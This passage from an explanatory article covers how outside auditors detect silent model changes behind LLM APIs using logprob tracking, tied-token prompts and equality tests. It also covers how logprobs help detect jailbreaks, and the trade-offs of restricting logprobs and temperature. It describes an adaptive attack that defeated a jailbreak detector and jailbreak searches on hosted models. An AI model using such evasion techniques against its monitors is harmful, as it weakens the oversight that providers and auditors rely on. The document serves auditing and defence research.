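In simulations, the test typically caught 77.4% of altered models, including quantised and fine-tuned ones. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven returned outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. For a closed model, an auditor has no trusted copy and can only compare the API's replies with its earlier ones.

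The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which compares average logprobs over time, is far cheaper. The auditor sends the single letter "x" ten times on each of two dates, and a program calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average logprobs on the first and second dates, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. The program shuffles the requests between dates to find out how large $S$ would be by chance. The method could detect a model after a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less reliable for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

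Chauvin and colleagues later developed a method that doesn't need logprobs but does need a very low temperature. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. If a change to the model raises one of two tied logits by 0.01, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and an auditor would need about 160,000 replies to measure the shift with any confidence. At temperature 0.001, dividing the logits by the temperature widens the gap to 10, so the probability rises to 99.995% and a few replies are enough to detect the change.

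To find such prompts, the researchers sent random single tokens three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced different replies. Rounding and small variations between requests made exact ties common, though in theory they should almost never occur. They found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 relatively cheap commercial endpoints (particular models as served by particular companies).

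The table compares the yearly cost of checking a model every hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures come from two papers that used different sets of models and changes, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Access needed | AUC | Yearly cost |
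|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | logprobs for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied tokens | text at the lowest temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing | text at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Questions from an algebra benchmark | text at temperature 0.1 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | text at temperature 1 | 0.67 | $146 |

Only the last method, which was the least accurate, would work unchanged on a model that hides its logprobs and fixes the temperature at 1. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. It made the tied-token method fail on two endpoints because the auditor couldn't see the first token the model generated.

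Using logprobs, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were on open-weight models that other companies hosted. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. The logprob method can't tell whether a new model or new hardware caused a change. The tied-token method found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, and the host's public changelog confirmed one.

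The cheapest checks require logprobs, but only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

Large substitutions are easier to detect from text alone. *KBF* (2026) reports a test, based on the limits of a model's knowledge, that caught all 155 substitutions it was tried on and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing and found that a reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two benchmarks.

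Text is less dependable for detecting subtler changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested replies from a small model stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 16. With one type of prompt, the change was detectable in 42% of replies. With another, it was detectable in only 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found output-based checks unreliable for quantised models and for services that replace the model on only some requests.

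Another approach is to make a provider prove that it ran the right model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic checks on a small random sample of requests, and reports that these reduced throughput by less than 1%. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's internals, but the provider would have to take part.

### Catching jailbreaks

Logprobs can help defenders as well as attackers. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, observed that models often gave the first token of a reply a lower probability when the prompt was a jailbreak. They think the attacker's instructions compete with the model's safety training, which makes the first token less certain.

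The detector adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's message, which tends to raise the first token's probability more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. It then recalculates the probability at a different temperature and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

Changing the temperature helps because it can reverse how two prompts rank by top-token probability. Suppose a harmless prompt gives three tokens logits of 10, 9 and 1, and a jailbreak gives them 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1, the top token's probability is 0.73 for the harmless prompt and 0.79 for the jailbreak, so the detector would rank them wrongly. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the ranking. The detector can calculate these probabilities from the logits without changing how the model samples its reply.

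The detector's AUC for prompts from one automated attack was 0.96 on Llama-2-7B and 0.80 on Vicuna-7B. Without the added instruction, the AUC on Vicuna was 0.17, much worse than guessing, because the attack had made the model more certain of its first token. The researchers also tested the detector on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, using jailbreaks developed on other models, and it scored 0.94 to 0.96. The check added about two seconds to a run that normally took 394 seconds.

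An attacker with full access to Vicuna and the detector reduced the detector's AUC to 0.48, no better than guessing. Attacks developed on other models were much less successful. These are all older models, and Chen and colleagues warn that results vary between models.

A provider can use this filtering method without sharing logprobs, because it already has them. Developers who want to run their own filter on a model that another company hosts lose the method if the API withholds logprobs. They could read the logprobs on their own servers without passing them to users, but an API that gives logprobs to all customers also gives them to any attackers among them.

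### Testing safety at a fixed temperature

When a provider fixes the temperature, safety testers can no longer test the model at other settings, but users can't choose those settings either. For the hosted model this is probably a net gain, because testers can use their whole budget on repeated samples at the one temperature users get.

The gain depends on the provider keeping the setting the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that its text-based test couldn't tell neighbouring temperatures apart. A provider could therefore change the temperature moderately without outside testers noticing, and the testers' earlier results might no longer apply.

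Losing logprobs does more harm to testing, particularly for rare failures. If a model begins a harmful answer once in 100,000 replies, a tester would need about 300,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one, but a service that received a million such requests could expect about ten. With logprobs, the tester can get the probability of the harmful answer's opening word from one request, provided that word is in the visible list. The tester still wouldn't know whether the model would finish the harmful answer. For a reasoning model, the probability also applies only to the specific reasoning that preceded it.

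Attackers benefit from this information too, but many jailbreaks need only text, whereas testers have no cheap substitute for measuring very small probabilities.

### Possible compromises

A provider could restrict logprobs and sampling controls to vetted evaluators. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access than that. With a model's weights, gradients and internal activations, they could run stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. The paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the risk of leaks.

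The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators "adequate free access" to their most capable models, the models' chains of thought, and versions with the fewest safety measures. The code makes an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. An evaluator could argue that adequate access includes logprobs and sampling controls.

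Vetted access works well for deep testing before or soon after a release. It is less useful for detecting later changes, because the model on an evaluator's special account may not be the one ordinary customers get. Anyone can run the monitoring methods above through an ordinary account, which makes it harder for a provider to treat the monitor differently.

Rounding logprobs would preserve some of their uses. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 still separates a probability of 55% (−0.6) from one of 95% (−0.1), which is enough for many classifiers. It would hide much of the detail that attackers need to recover weights, but it would also make small changes to a model harder to detect.

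Noise that stays the same for each prompt, like the noise Carlini and colleagues tested, might be a better compromise. An auditor tracking logprobs sends the same prompt every time, so the noise would cancel out when they compared two dates. No one appears to have tested logprob tracking with this kind of noise. Neither rounding nor noise would reliably stop jailbreak searches, which worked on GPT-4 Turbo even though its logprobs varied between requests.

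OpenAI made a third compromise in March 2024, when it separated logit bias from logprobs. Cohen and colleagues' method works with this change because the method reads probabilities from the unmodified model and applies the biases later. Researchers who want to score unlikely answers lose the most, but auditors can still track logprobs, since that never required logit bias.

### What open-weight models leave open

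Anyone who runs an open-weight model, including an attacker, keeps every control described here, whatever companies decide about their APIs. Safety tests at a single recommended temperature are therefore weak evidence of how a downloaded model will behave when an attacker runs it.

Customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may still lack these controls. But unlike with a closed model, an auditor can download the weights and use them as the trusted copy that model equality testing needs.

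Researchers can also use open models to study attacks and defences that they can no longer test through closed APIs. Most of the experiments on adaptation, change detection and jailbreak detection described above used models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for the largest closed models, and outsiders can't check this without the access that providers have removed.
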